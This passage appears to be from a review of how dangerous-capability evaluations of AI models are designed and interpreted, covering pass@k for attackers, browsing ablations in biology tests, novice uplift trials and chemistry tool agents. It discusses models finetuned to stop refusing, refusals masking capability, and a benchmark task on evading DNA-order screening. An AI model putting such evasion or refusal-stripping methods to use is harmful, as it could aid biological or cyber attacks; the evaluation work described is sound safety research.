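Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep raising the number of attempts until the score stops improving, and that they demonstrate this plateau. This is better than arbitrarily choosing three or five attempts, but a score can level off and then rise again after many more attempts. On a benchmark of two tasks, one with a 50% chance of success per attempt and the other with a 0.1% chance, the expected score rises only from 49% to 50% between 5 and 10 attempts, but reaches 82% at 1,000. It would be safer to base k on the number of attempts the attacker could make, and to use the curve as a check.

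### When an attacker gets many attempts

Pass@k is a realistic measure of the threat if each failure uses few resources, nobody notices the failures and the attacker can recognise a success. Offline tasks meet all three conditions. For example, someone looking for a weakness in a program on their own computer can restore the original state after every failure, run many copies at once and see immediately whether an attack worked. The attempts use only computing time, and a valuable target can justify a great deal of it.

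Wei and colleagues call such settings non-stateful, because the attacker can return to the starting point. In a stateful setting, earlier actions leave traces. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a company may start watching its network more closely. Wei and colleagues set k to 1 in stateful settings, so pass@1 is the relevant score.

That may be too strict, since one failure does not always give an attacker away. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads to the attacker being shut out for good. With unlimited retries until then, the chance of ever succeeding is:

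p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of leading to exclusion, the chance of succeeding before being excluded is about 21%. With thirty attempts that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one success would be 79%. Few cyber tests measure how often failures lead to exclusion, and AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so a pass@k from such a range is little evidence of how an attacker would do on a monitored network.

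Attackers can get around detection. An attacker may be able to build a copy of the target, practise on it as often as necessary and then attack the real one once. Pass@k then describes the practice, while success against the real target depends on how reliably the finished attack works there. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can also move on after each failure, so a thousand companies allow a thousand attempts even if each allows only one. Attempts also add up across the many malicious users of a widely available model, any one of whom might succeed.

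Pass@k with a large k is a poor fit for laboratory work. If a procedure takes three weeks, ten attempts in a row take seven months, and each one uses up materials. It may be unclear which step of a failed experiment went wrong, and confirming a success may take special equipment. For a small group with one laboratory, pass@1, or perhaps pass@2 or pass@3, is more realistic than pass@30. A large k is more reasonable for chemistry or biology questions that a program can check, because a wrong answer wastes almost no time or materials.

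Pass@k can also be too low, because it assumes that every attempt starts afresh, while a real attacker learns from failure. Wei and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for secondary-school students. After each failed attempt, the model read the record of what went wrong and rewrote its own instructions for the next one. This found more solutions than the same number of independent attempts. With 8 hours on one high-end graphics chip, costing under $36, the success rate rose by more than 40%, from 58% to at least 81%. The model and tasks were modest, and a newer model might need less help, but a tester who wants to represent a persistent attacker should let some attempts build on earlier ones. Those attempts aren't independent, so the unbiased formula doesn't apply to them, and the tester has to run the whole sequence several times and count how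 often it succeeds.

### When every attempt has to work

For an attacker with a single chance, or an operation that repeats the same step on many machines, reliability matters more than the best result. The estimate of pass^k follows the same reasoning as before. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives it as the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

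If eight of ten attempts succeeded, pass^5 is 56 ÷ 252, meaning the model would succeed on five attempts in a row about 22% of the time. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an agent with GPT-4o solved 22.2% of the hardest tasks on one attempt and 8.9% on all three attempts. The second figure would have been about 1% if every task had been equally difficult, so the agent solved a few tasks reliably and the others only sometimes or not at all.

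This measure is also useful for testing safeguards. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that would cause harm if carried out without thinking. An agent passes a task only if all five attempts are free of safety violations, so its failure rate is pass@5 with a violation counted as a success.

Predictions of pass@k and pass^k that assume independent attempts are wrong if something hidden affects all the attempts at a task, such as a slow server on the day of the test. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that success on all k attempts is then more common than p^k predicts. By the same logic, failure on all k is also more common than predicted, so pass@k is lower. A large gap between prediction and result is a reason to look for a shared cause before treating the attempts as independent.

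### Choosing an answer without a checker

A written plan or a piece of scientific advice has no flag to confirm that it is correct. Someone who receives ten different answers has to pick one, but pass@10 counts a success if any of the ten is correct. Chen and colleagues found that a finetuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of programming problems with one attempt, and that at least one of 100 attempts was right on 77.5% of problems. When they ran no tests and chose the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%, so most of the gain from repeated attempts was lost.

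Brown and colleagues found an even wider gap in mathematics. With 100 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer on 82.9% of problems, and with 10,000 it did so on 98.4%. To choose a final answer, they tried voting, which takes the most common answer, and a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the best of these methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't find a right answer that the model rarely gives, because a wrong one will be more common. Voting also did worse than a single agent in David and Gervais's cyber experiment.

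Repeated attempts with an imperfect checker raise accuracy, but only to a limit. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker will accept 500 right ones and 475 wrong ones. A user who keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer will therefore be right about 51% of the time. That is about ten times the accuracy of a single attempt, but allowing more attempts will not raise it further.

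Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this limit in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models retry programming problems until a program passed a basic set of tests, then applied a much more thorough set. Programs from weaker models failed the second set more often, and some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the basic tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one.

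In a laboratory, following a wrong answer may waste weeks. Novices are also poor at checking answers, because someone who could reliably spot the right one would need less help from the model. An expert might get most of the benefit of ten attempts and a beginner almost none. For such tasks, testers can have people with the attacker's level of knowledge choose among the model's answers, and report how often the chosen answer is correct alongside pass@1 and pass@k.

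## Adding web search and documents to biology and chemistry tests

Researchers look up protocols, the written instructions for experiments, in journals and on websites, and they find gene sequences in public databases. A model without search has only what it learned in training, so a browser is an obvious addition to a biology or chemistry test. Published gains from adding one range from about one percentage point to much more, partly because testers measure different things.

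### What search adds to a model, and what a model adds to a person

Running the same questions with and without a browser shows how much search adds to a model's score, which helps a developer find the highest-scoring set-up. It can't show how much the model helps a person, because that person could have searched the web without it.

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people beyond what they can do with the internet alone. They compare a group that has only the internet with a group that also has a model. Capability thresholds often depend on this comparison. For example, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that they would not otherwise have had.

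Giving a model web search can raise its own score much more than it raises the scores of people using the model. Suppose a model answers 50% of a set of questions alone and 65% with a browser. People with only the internet answer 60%. People with both the internet and the model answer 70%, whether or not the model has a browser, because they can find documents themselves and paste them in. The browser then adds 15 points to the model's score but nothing to the scores of people using the model, who gain 10 points from it either way.

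How much search helps also depends on the task. Some questions are self-contained and require only knowledge and judgement to answer. Search helps with these only if the model lacks a fact that somebody has written down. Other tasks require the agent to find a record in a database, match it with a paper and combine them, and many of these are impossible without search. A small gain from search on self-contained questions is therefore poor evidence that search adds little to research work.

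### Biology scores with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) has the clearest published comparisons of scores with and without browsing. Deep research is an agent that OpenAI built on an early version of o3 and trained to search the web, read files and write reports. OpenAI ran the released version both ways on several biology tests.

| Test | Without and with browsing | Difference in points |
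|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 27% and 28% | 1 |
| BioLP-Bench | | 2 |
| WMDP biology | 87% and 90% | 3 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 68% and 72% | 4 |

For the last row, OpenAI reports a 4-point uplift from browsing but lists the scores "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%, which would mean that browsing lowered the score. The two numbers are probably in the wrong order. On BioLP-Bench, the released model did better with browsing, but OpenAI's discussion gives only the size of the difference, not the two scores.

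These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. This version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so one percentage point is about one question. BioLP-Bench has 800 questions, but they come from only 11 protocols, and questions about the same protocol are likely to be similar in difficulty. The WMDP gain is less likely to be due to chance, because 3 points on 1,520 questions is about 46 more correct answers. The model previously got only 13% of the questions wrong, so this gain removed about a quarter of its errors.

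A browser adds little on tests like ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge test, largely because of the kinds of questions they use. In ProtocolQA, the model has to say how to fix a protocol that contains a deliberate error, given the disappointing result it led to, so it already has the relevant document. The tacit knowledge test uses questions chosen because their answers are obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the protocol, so few of the answers should be on the web.

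The score without browsing is also an imperfect baseline, because OpenAI trained deep research to work with a browser and the model had less practice working without one. A model trained to answer from memory might have scored higher without browsing, and the true gain from search would then be even smaller.

Refusals can completely hide the gain from search. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version of deep research scored 0% because it refused to answer. A research version without the additional safety training scored above 20% in every category, even without browsing. Anyone who tested only the released version would have recorded 0% with or without browsing, and might have concluded that search made no difference.

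For some tests, OpenAI says browsing improved performance but does not give the size of the gain in the text. The released deep research model scored 55% with browsing on 350 virology questions that include images, but OpenAI's discussion gives no score without browsing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a later agent that combines deep research with a visual browser and a command line. It reports "some uplift from browsing" on the tacit knowledge test, also without a number in the text.

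The same card shows that a browsing score can depend on which websites the agent can reach. OpenAI had earlier published a ProtocolQA score of 43% for a version of o3 with browsing and without refusals. The card gives that version a lower score because OpenAI had since done more to keep the model from finding test material online. A browsing score is hard to interpret unless the tester says which sites were blocked.

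None of these pairs covers chemistry. OpenAI ran WMDP's chemistry questions on deep research but left the results out of the system card. For ChatGPT agent, it prioritized biological tests because it considered the potential harm more severe.

### Search and finetuning together

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to release. They trained it to stop refusing, to use a browser and to do well on biology tasks. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser, but do not say how much came from each.

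The released model scored zero on the long-form threat questions because it refused them, so part of the rise on that test comes from answers the model could already have given. To separate the effect of browsing from the effect of removing refusals, a tester would need to run both the refusing model and the compliant one with and without a browser. The browser made little difference in the team's cyber tests. The finetuned cyber model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4%.

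Wallace and colleagues gave their finetuned gpt-oss a browser but ran most of the other open-weight models without one, which they acknowledge understates what those models could do. To estimate the effect of browsing on DeepSeek R1, they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1. Perplexity may also have finetuned the model, so the difference between the product and plain R1 may not come from search alone. On a group of external biology tests, the finetuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with browsing.

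More recent cards also contain comparisons that a reader could mistake for the effect of search. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 compares that model's biology scores with those of GPT-5.5 and of GPT-5.5 Pro, which has roughly ten times the inference budget. Those differences reflect training and computation. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, also compares different models, giving Mythos Preview a score of 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, within a range of 0.40 to 0.57 for the models compared.

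### Finding the right document and using it

Literature tests show a clearer benefit from search. LAB-Bench, an early set of practical biology tasks, was published in 2024, when models had little access to search. It used multiple-choice answers and usually gave the model the figure or gene sequence it needed. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor with about 1,900 tasks. Most of these need a written answer, and many require the model to find the source itself. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on matching groups of LAB-Bench tasks, depending on the model and the type of task.

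The team tested leading models both without tools and with the available tools, mainly web search and code execution. The tools helped substantially on questions about specific research papers, patents and clinical trials. They also helped on questions about supplementary files, though scores there remained well below those for the main text of papers. Database questions remained among the hardest in the set. Laurent and colleagues chart the paired scores but describe the gains in words, so the text does not give exact differences.

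The models received search and code execution together, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two tools. The researchers think search explains the gains on literature questions. This is very likely, because experts wrote each of those questions so that only one source would answer it. The researchers credit code execution for the gains on DNA sequence questions, because it lets the model calculate an answer instead of estimating it.

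For figures and tables, LABBench2 isolates the search step. It asks the same questions in three ways:

1. The model receives an image of the figure or table.
2. The model receives the whole paper and has to find the figure or table in it.
3. The model receives only the question and has to find the paper as well.

Scores fell at each stage. The models read figures, and especially tables, quite well when given them, but did much worse when they had to find the paper first. This design is useful for a dangerous-capability test because a better search tool might help a model that fails with search but succeeds when the tester provides the document, while more searching won't help a model that fails even with the document.

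A document can also be relevant but unreliable. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), the paper on the agent PaperQA2, included an exercise in which human raters judged only whether claims contradicted passages from scientific papers. The raters were instructed not to consider which was true. An agent that reads accurately could pass such a test and still rely on a bad paper. LABBench2 has 150 tasks that address this weakness by asking why an expert panel excluded a particular study from a review.

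Search can matter more on questions that require the literature. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search. OpenAI reports that the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which tends to exaggerate any other model's advantage. Four correct answers out of ten are also compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. On other hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, where search was less central, the agent did no better than o3.

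SecureBio also had a problem with the product during two of its other tests. ChatGPT agent stopped running long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and it then scored below o3. A tester who looked only at the final scores might have blamed the model, so it helps to record how many searches the agent made and which pages it opened.

### Retrieving sequences without completing the design

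Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show that web search can help an agent complete one part of a task but not the rest. The institute gave agents web search and bioinformatics packages (programs for working with biological data) and asked them to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. An agent has to identify the right DNA fragments, retrieve their sequences, join them in the correct order and save the result in a suitable file.

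In an easier version, the institute gave the agent the database keys for the sequences. In a harder one, the agent had only high-level instructions and had to work out which sequences it needed and where to find them. By 2025, models could retrieve sequences even in the harder version, but they still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

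It is better to report scores for both retrieval and the whole design, because the whole-design score alone would have hidden this progress and the retrieval score alone would have exaggerated the agents' ability. The institute estimates that AI assistance might shorten this work from weeks to days, mainly because the agents can gather information and use specialist tools. That estimate assumes somebody can correct the remaining errors, which a novice may be unable to do.

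Laurent and colleagues found that models performed very poorly on DNA tasks when they had to retrieve the sequences, which seems to contradict the institute's result. Differences in tools and scoring are more plausible explanations than differences in models, because LABBench2 included newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5. The institute supplied bioinformatics packages and examined retrieval as a separate step, while LABBench2 mainly supplied general search and code execution and required a correct final answer. An agent that retrieved the right sequence but then made a mistake with it would succeed only on the institute's measure.

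### Knowledge that training left out

Some developers try to make a model safer by removing hazardous material from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, proposes such filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that removing certain data can keep a model from learning harmful skills while it retains harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the method is.

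Filtering training data keeps text out of a model's training, but a scaffold can still put that text into its context. If the model can understand and apply the text, a test without search will overstate the safeguard's strength. LABBench2 gives some reason to expect this, because models with tools often answered questions that required a particular paper. But those models had ordinary scientific training. A filtered model may also lack the background to understand a specialist document, in which case finding the document would help it much less.

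Testing a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, both with and without the relevant documents, would show how much protection filtering still gives when a model can look things up. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 60% from memory and 75% with documents, and the filtered one scores 30% and 70%. Filtering then lowers the score by 30 points without documents but only 5 points with them. If the filtered model scored 40% with documents instead, most of the protection would remain.

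Wallace and colleagues report a weaker test of filtering. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The team compared the model with o4-mini, which was about equally capable in general but had not had the same reduction in biology data. After both were trained to stop refusing, their biology scores were similar. This is little evidence of how models that never saw the subject at all would score, because the biology data left in gpt-oss's training may cover much of what was removed.

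### The internet-only baseline

An uplift study measures how much a model helps by comparing people who use it with people who have only the internet. The internet-only group is harder to set up than it used to be, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. If participants can read those answers, both groups get help from a model, and the measured benefit shrinks.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, on both the devices and the network. The internet group could use search engines, databases, textbooks, videos and scientific papers. Participants could read online forums but could not post questions, send messages or use email, which prevented them from asking human experts. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in this group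 said they had occasionally used AI for the study anyway. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

These restrictions make the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because a determined novice could normally ask for advice on forums. If that advice would have helped, the study overstates what the model adds for such a novice. The baseline also changes as better videos and guides appear, so an estimate may not hold a year later, even for the same model.

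### Novices writing protocols

Models appear to help people without a scientific background considerably in writing protocols. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet.

The institute's trends report says the model group had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol, but it does not give either group's success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 54% of the model group did. If only 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the model group would be about 34%. The advantage is large either way, but its practical importance depends on those rates.

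The institute usually judges protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. Language models do the grading, and the institute checked selected protocols in a laboratory to validate the scale. Those checks make the scores more credible than grading alone would, but a protocol that is feasible for a trained person can still be too hard for a beginner.

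Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with human participants. According to *Section 2*, their mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of the model. This range does not show how much of the gain came from the agent's tools. People assisted by Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those assisted by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Novices in a laboratory

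Hong and colleagues tested whether this kind of help leads to success in practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to a group with internet access only and 77 to a group that also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block hazardous exchanges. Before they were assigned to groups, all participants had four hours of training in using language models.

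The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus used as a laboratory stand-in. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

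Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have made success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely.

The trial was so imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

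Other results lean towards a modest benefit:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the people who attended nearly all the sessions, it was 79.7% against 62.5%, which met the standard.
- The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.
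- At 21 of 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks, a larger share of the model group got that far. The steps are not independent, because a person has to pass the early ones to reach the later ones.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to language models raised the success rate on a typical task 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The pooled analysis uses more of the data than the main analysis, but the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had finished. The significant result for growing cells is one of several they calculated. Given all the results, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for people using these models in this way.

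### Why good protocols may not lead to finished experiments

The laboratory trial's imprecision does not fully explain why its result differs from that of the institute's protocol study. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.7, about 19 people in the model group would have finished, rather than the four who did. Their success rate would have been 3.8 times the internet group's, well above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. If models had multiplied the odds by 2.8, the bottom of the institute's interval, about 13 people would have finished. That ratio would have been 2.5, just below the upper limit, so the trial cannot rule out an effect of that size.

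Time is one possible reason for the difference. A model may help someone write a feasible protocol on the first try, but a person with eight weeks can try repeatedly. Suppose an internet user has a 20% chance of finding or writing a feasible protocol on each try and a model user has a 54% chance. After one try, model users would be 2.7 times as likely to have one. After five independent tries, 67% of internet users and 98% of model users would have one, so model users would be only about 1.5 times as likely.

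Practical skill then limits both groups. If only one in ten people with a feasible protocol can carry it out, then in groups the size of those in the trial, about five internet users and seven or eight model users would finish. A study that small could not reliably detect the difference. Real participants vary in skill and do not try independently, but this simple calculation shows how a large advantage in written protocols can nearly disappear when people try to carry them out.

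Some laboratory knowledge is also hard to put into text, such as how healthy cells look or how to avoid contaminating a sample. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

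Novices may also fail to get the best answer from a model or to recognise a bad one. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to the model. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Using a model more did not predict success at growing cells, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither pattern proves cause and effect, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better experiments, while others may ask more because their experiments are going wrong.

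Better tools might have helped with the DNA assembly task, where the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents with search and bioinformatics packages could already retrieve the right sequence, although they still made mistakes when assembling the design.

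Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their result as a worst case or as an estimate for models with additional scaffolding and tools. Their participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make the real task harder for both groups. A further trial could compare novices using ordinary chat models with novices using an agent that has sequence databases and design software, to show how much the tools add in laboratory work.

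## Chemistry and laboratory agents that operate specialist tools

The novices in the laboratory trial asked models for advice and did everything else themselves. In some other setups, the model directly runs software made for chemists or biologists, and sometimes a laboratory robot as well. Developers often demonstrate such an agent by having it make a compound or improve a process. A demonstration shows that the model and its equipment can do the job together. To measure how much one part contributed, a tester needs an ablation, which repeats the test with only that part removed.

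### How a model operates a chemistry program

Chemistry programs need their input in an exact form. Many read SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, and a single wrong character can describe a different molecule or none at all. The scaffold therefore gives the model a list of tools, with the purpose of each and the input it expects. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, built an agent called ChemCrow in this way, with GPT-4 as its model. When a user asked for an insect repellent, ChemCrow ran the usual agent loop, roughly as follows:

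1. The model called a search tool and settled on a compound, DEET.
2. It used another tool to convert the name to SMILES.
3. It passed the SMILES to a program that plans syntheses.
4. It sent the plan to RoboRXN, an IBM platform that runs chemical reactions by remote control. The platform checks each procedure and reports faults such as too little solvent. ChemCrow can correct these faults and resubmit the procedure without human help.

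Developers had to connect each early agent to its tools separately. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard released in late 2024, a tool needs to be packaged only once for any compatible agent to use it. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, compares the protocol to USB, but adds that an agent with access to a tool may still not use it well. Developers now also write skill files, which contain instructions on how to run a standard analysis or when to distrust a result. Choosing the right tool can also be difficult. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) points out that many chemistry tools take similar inputs but rest on different assumptions, and that an early mistake affects every later tool call.

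### ChemCrow and Coscientist in 2023

ChemCrow and a similar agent, Coscientist, appeared in April 2023. They are now mainly of historical interest, but the problems in judging them remain.

ChemCrow had 18 tools for searching the literature, analysing molecules, planning reactions and checking safety. It used RoboRXN to synthesise the repellent and three known catalysts, and all four syntheses produced the expected compounds. It also trained a small statistical model to propose a new light-absorbing molecule with a target absorption peak of 369 nanometres. The molecule's measured peak was at 336 nanometres.

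Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. Expert chemists graded the answers for correct chemistry, sound reasoning and completeness, and clearly preferred ChemCrow's, especially on the harder tasks. GPT-4 alone did better on a few easy tasks, such as planning a synthesis of paracetamol, which it could probably recall from training. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers in the role of a teacher. It gave higher marks to the answers produced without tools, because they were fluent and looked complete. A tester who relied on those marks would have concluded that the tools made the answers worse. The researchers suggest that a model that doesn't know enough to answer a question doesn't know enough to mark it either.

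This comparison is more informative than a demonstration alone because it uses the same model with and without the tools. But the bare GPT-4 lacked the loop as well as all 18 tools, so the comparison cannot show what any one tool added. The researchers also designed the tasks partly to test the use of chemistry tools, which favours the agent. In a dangerous-capability test, ChemCrow would stop when it found that a molecule was a known controlled chemical, and that failure would come from the toolkit's safeguard rather than a lack of ability.

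*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described Coscientist, which combined a planner with web search, code execution, technical documentation search and access to laboratory automation. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) lists a synthesis of ibuprofen and two standard coupling reactions among Coscientist's experiments. The Coscientist team initially withheld the code and prompts because of safety concerns. A later study counted only six tasks in the system's evaluation. Six tasks are enough to show that the parts work together, but too few to usefully estimate what each part adds.

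### When chemistry tools help and when they get in the way

That later study was by Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), who built *ChemToolAgent* to find out whether tools help across chemistry more generally. They ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without 29 tools. One set of tests had 14 specialised tasks about structures, reactions and properties, with 50 questions each. The other had 386 exam-style questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the specialised tasks and all three sets of exam questions:

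| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the reactants for a molecule | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Name a structure | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| School and college questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
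| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

On the specialised tasks, the agents' performance came mostly from their tools. Conventional prediction programs, run without a language model, scored 42% on finding reactants and 78% on predicting products, almost exactly the same as the agents. The language model contributed by choosing the right program and giving it the right input.

Agents can also use good tools badly. A conventional program correctly predicted whether a drug was toxic 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the GPT-4o agent and only 58% for the Claude agent. In one case, the GPT-4o agent got the correct answer from its toxicity predictor, then consulted a second tool that gave a different answer and accepted the second answer.

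Tools lowered the score in five of the six comparisons on exam questions. The exception was Claude on calculation questions, for which it often ran Python. A chemist and two doctoral students examined the GPT-4o agent's failures. Over 99% of its 102 errors on the specialised tasks came from the tools, mostly from imperfect predictions. On the school and college questions, over 90% of its 64 errors were reasoning errors, usually small mistakes partway through. In one case, the agent ruled out an option in its analysis and then chose it as the answer. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model loses track of the problem when it also has to choose tools and interpret their output.

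Poor elicitation probably caused some of the loss. When the researchers added five worked examples of tool use, the Claude agent's score on the school and college questions rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, above the 78.6% that Claude scored alone with five examples. The GPT-4o agent also improved, to 75.7%, but still scored below GPT-4o alone. The question set also exaggerates the loss, because the researchers had removed questions that every model answered correctly in early trials.

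A test that provides every available tool may therefore understate the model's knowledge. It is safer to run development tasks both with and without the tools, then choose the better set-up for each type of question.

### What tools correct and what they leave

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison with newer models in *Crucible*, a set of 1,078 tasks that resemble the work of a research chemist. They gave fourteen models 75 specialist tools, plus general tools for running Python and handling files, then repeated every task with all tool calls disabled. Every model did better with tools. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 with them and 0.239 without. *Crucible* has no exam-style questions like those in ChemToolAgent, so this result does not contradict the losses on those questions.

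Scores without tools did not reliably predict scores with them. MiMo-V2.6-Flash and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same without tools (0.195 and 0.194), but with tools they scored 0.509 and 0.389.

The ablation removed the specialist and general tools together, so it cannot show how well agents would have scored with Python alone. Some tasks may also be impossible without tools. For example, an agent gets no credit for recommending reaction conditions it has not tested. But these optimisation tasks and those that require simulation files make up a small part of the set. Even if GLM-5.3 scored zero on all of them without tools, they would account for less than 0.03 of its 0.306 gain.

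Tools are most reliable at correcting mechanical errors. In ChemToolAgent's tests, when GPT-4o converted chemical names to structures without tools, a third of its answers were not valid molecules; with tools, all of them were valid. Its accuracy at working out a formula from a structure rose from 8% to 100%. A calculator removes arithmetic errors, and a database supplies measurements that the model never learned.

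Errors of judgement are harder to remove. *Crucible* includes seven design tasks that no molecule can satisfy, and the correct response is to report this. The agents proposed a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a constraint was impossible to meet. On another task, a tool's output showed that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's preferred structure had the wrong formula, but the agent still ranked it first. GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might stop a reaction, dismissed the idea and predicted a yield of 80%, when the measured yield was 0.5%.

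A program can also finish normally after the agent has chosen an unsuitable method. All 14 models made errors on calculation tasks even when every calculation had completed. Prior knowledge sometimes hindered the models. In one group of optimisation tasks, the three best models overall started with the same few ingredients and rarely tried the one that usually gave the highest yield. The model that ranked first at optimisation ranked twelfth overall.

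*Crucible* cannot test physical handling because its laboratory tasks use simulators and earlier measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly distinguishes completing a research workflow on a computer from fully automating experimental science.

### Biology agents and biosecurity benchmarks

CRISPR-GPT, an agent for planning gene-editing experiments, combines a language model with expert knowledge, recent literature and design programs. According to *CRISPR-GPT for Agentic Automation of Gene-editing Experiments* (2024), it divides the design into steps, and the user can watch and correct it. A successful experiment planned this way is evidence of what the model, these resources and the user's corrections can achieve together, but it does not show how well the model would have done without the design programs.

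The agent in *Biomni* has a much wider range, with 150 tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases according to the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology*. *Biomni* mainly claims that the complete system performs well on many kinds of biomedical task, which again leaves open how much the tools contribute. The review argues that, at least in pathology, the benefit of combining a general model with specialist tools is still a hypothesis that researchers need to test against matched systems.

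*ToolUniverse* (2025) includes a proper ablation of such a toolkit. The same agent and model answered questions about biological databases and sequences with and without the platform's tools, in both Claude Code and Codex. The tools substantially improved accuracy. Both types of question depend on looking things up or calculating exactly, which is probably where the tools help most. Agents with these tools also outperformed Biomni, but the systems differed in more than their tools. *BioTool* (2026) reports that human raters found answers more accurate when the same models had tools, though only for questions that needed a single tool call.

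*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) presents three biosecurity tasks on which AI companies have reported results. One is to design DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence, and another is to write code for a robot that assembles them. The third tests whether an agent can get around the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Eight models attempted each task ten times. Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience had up to five hours per task.

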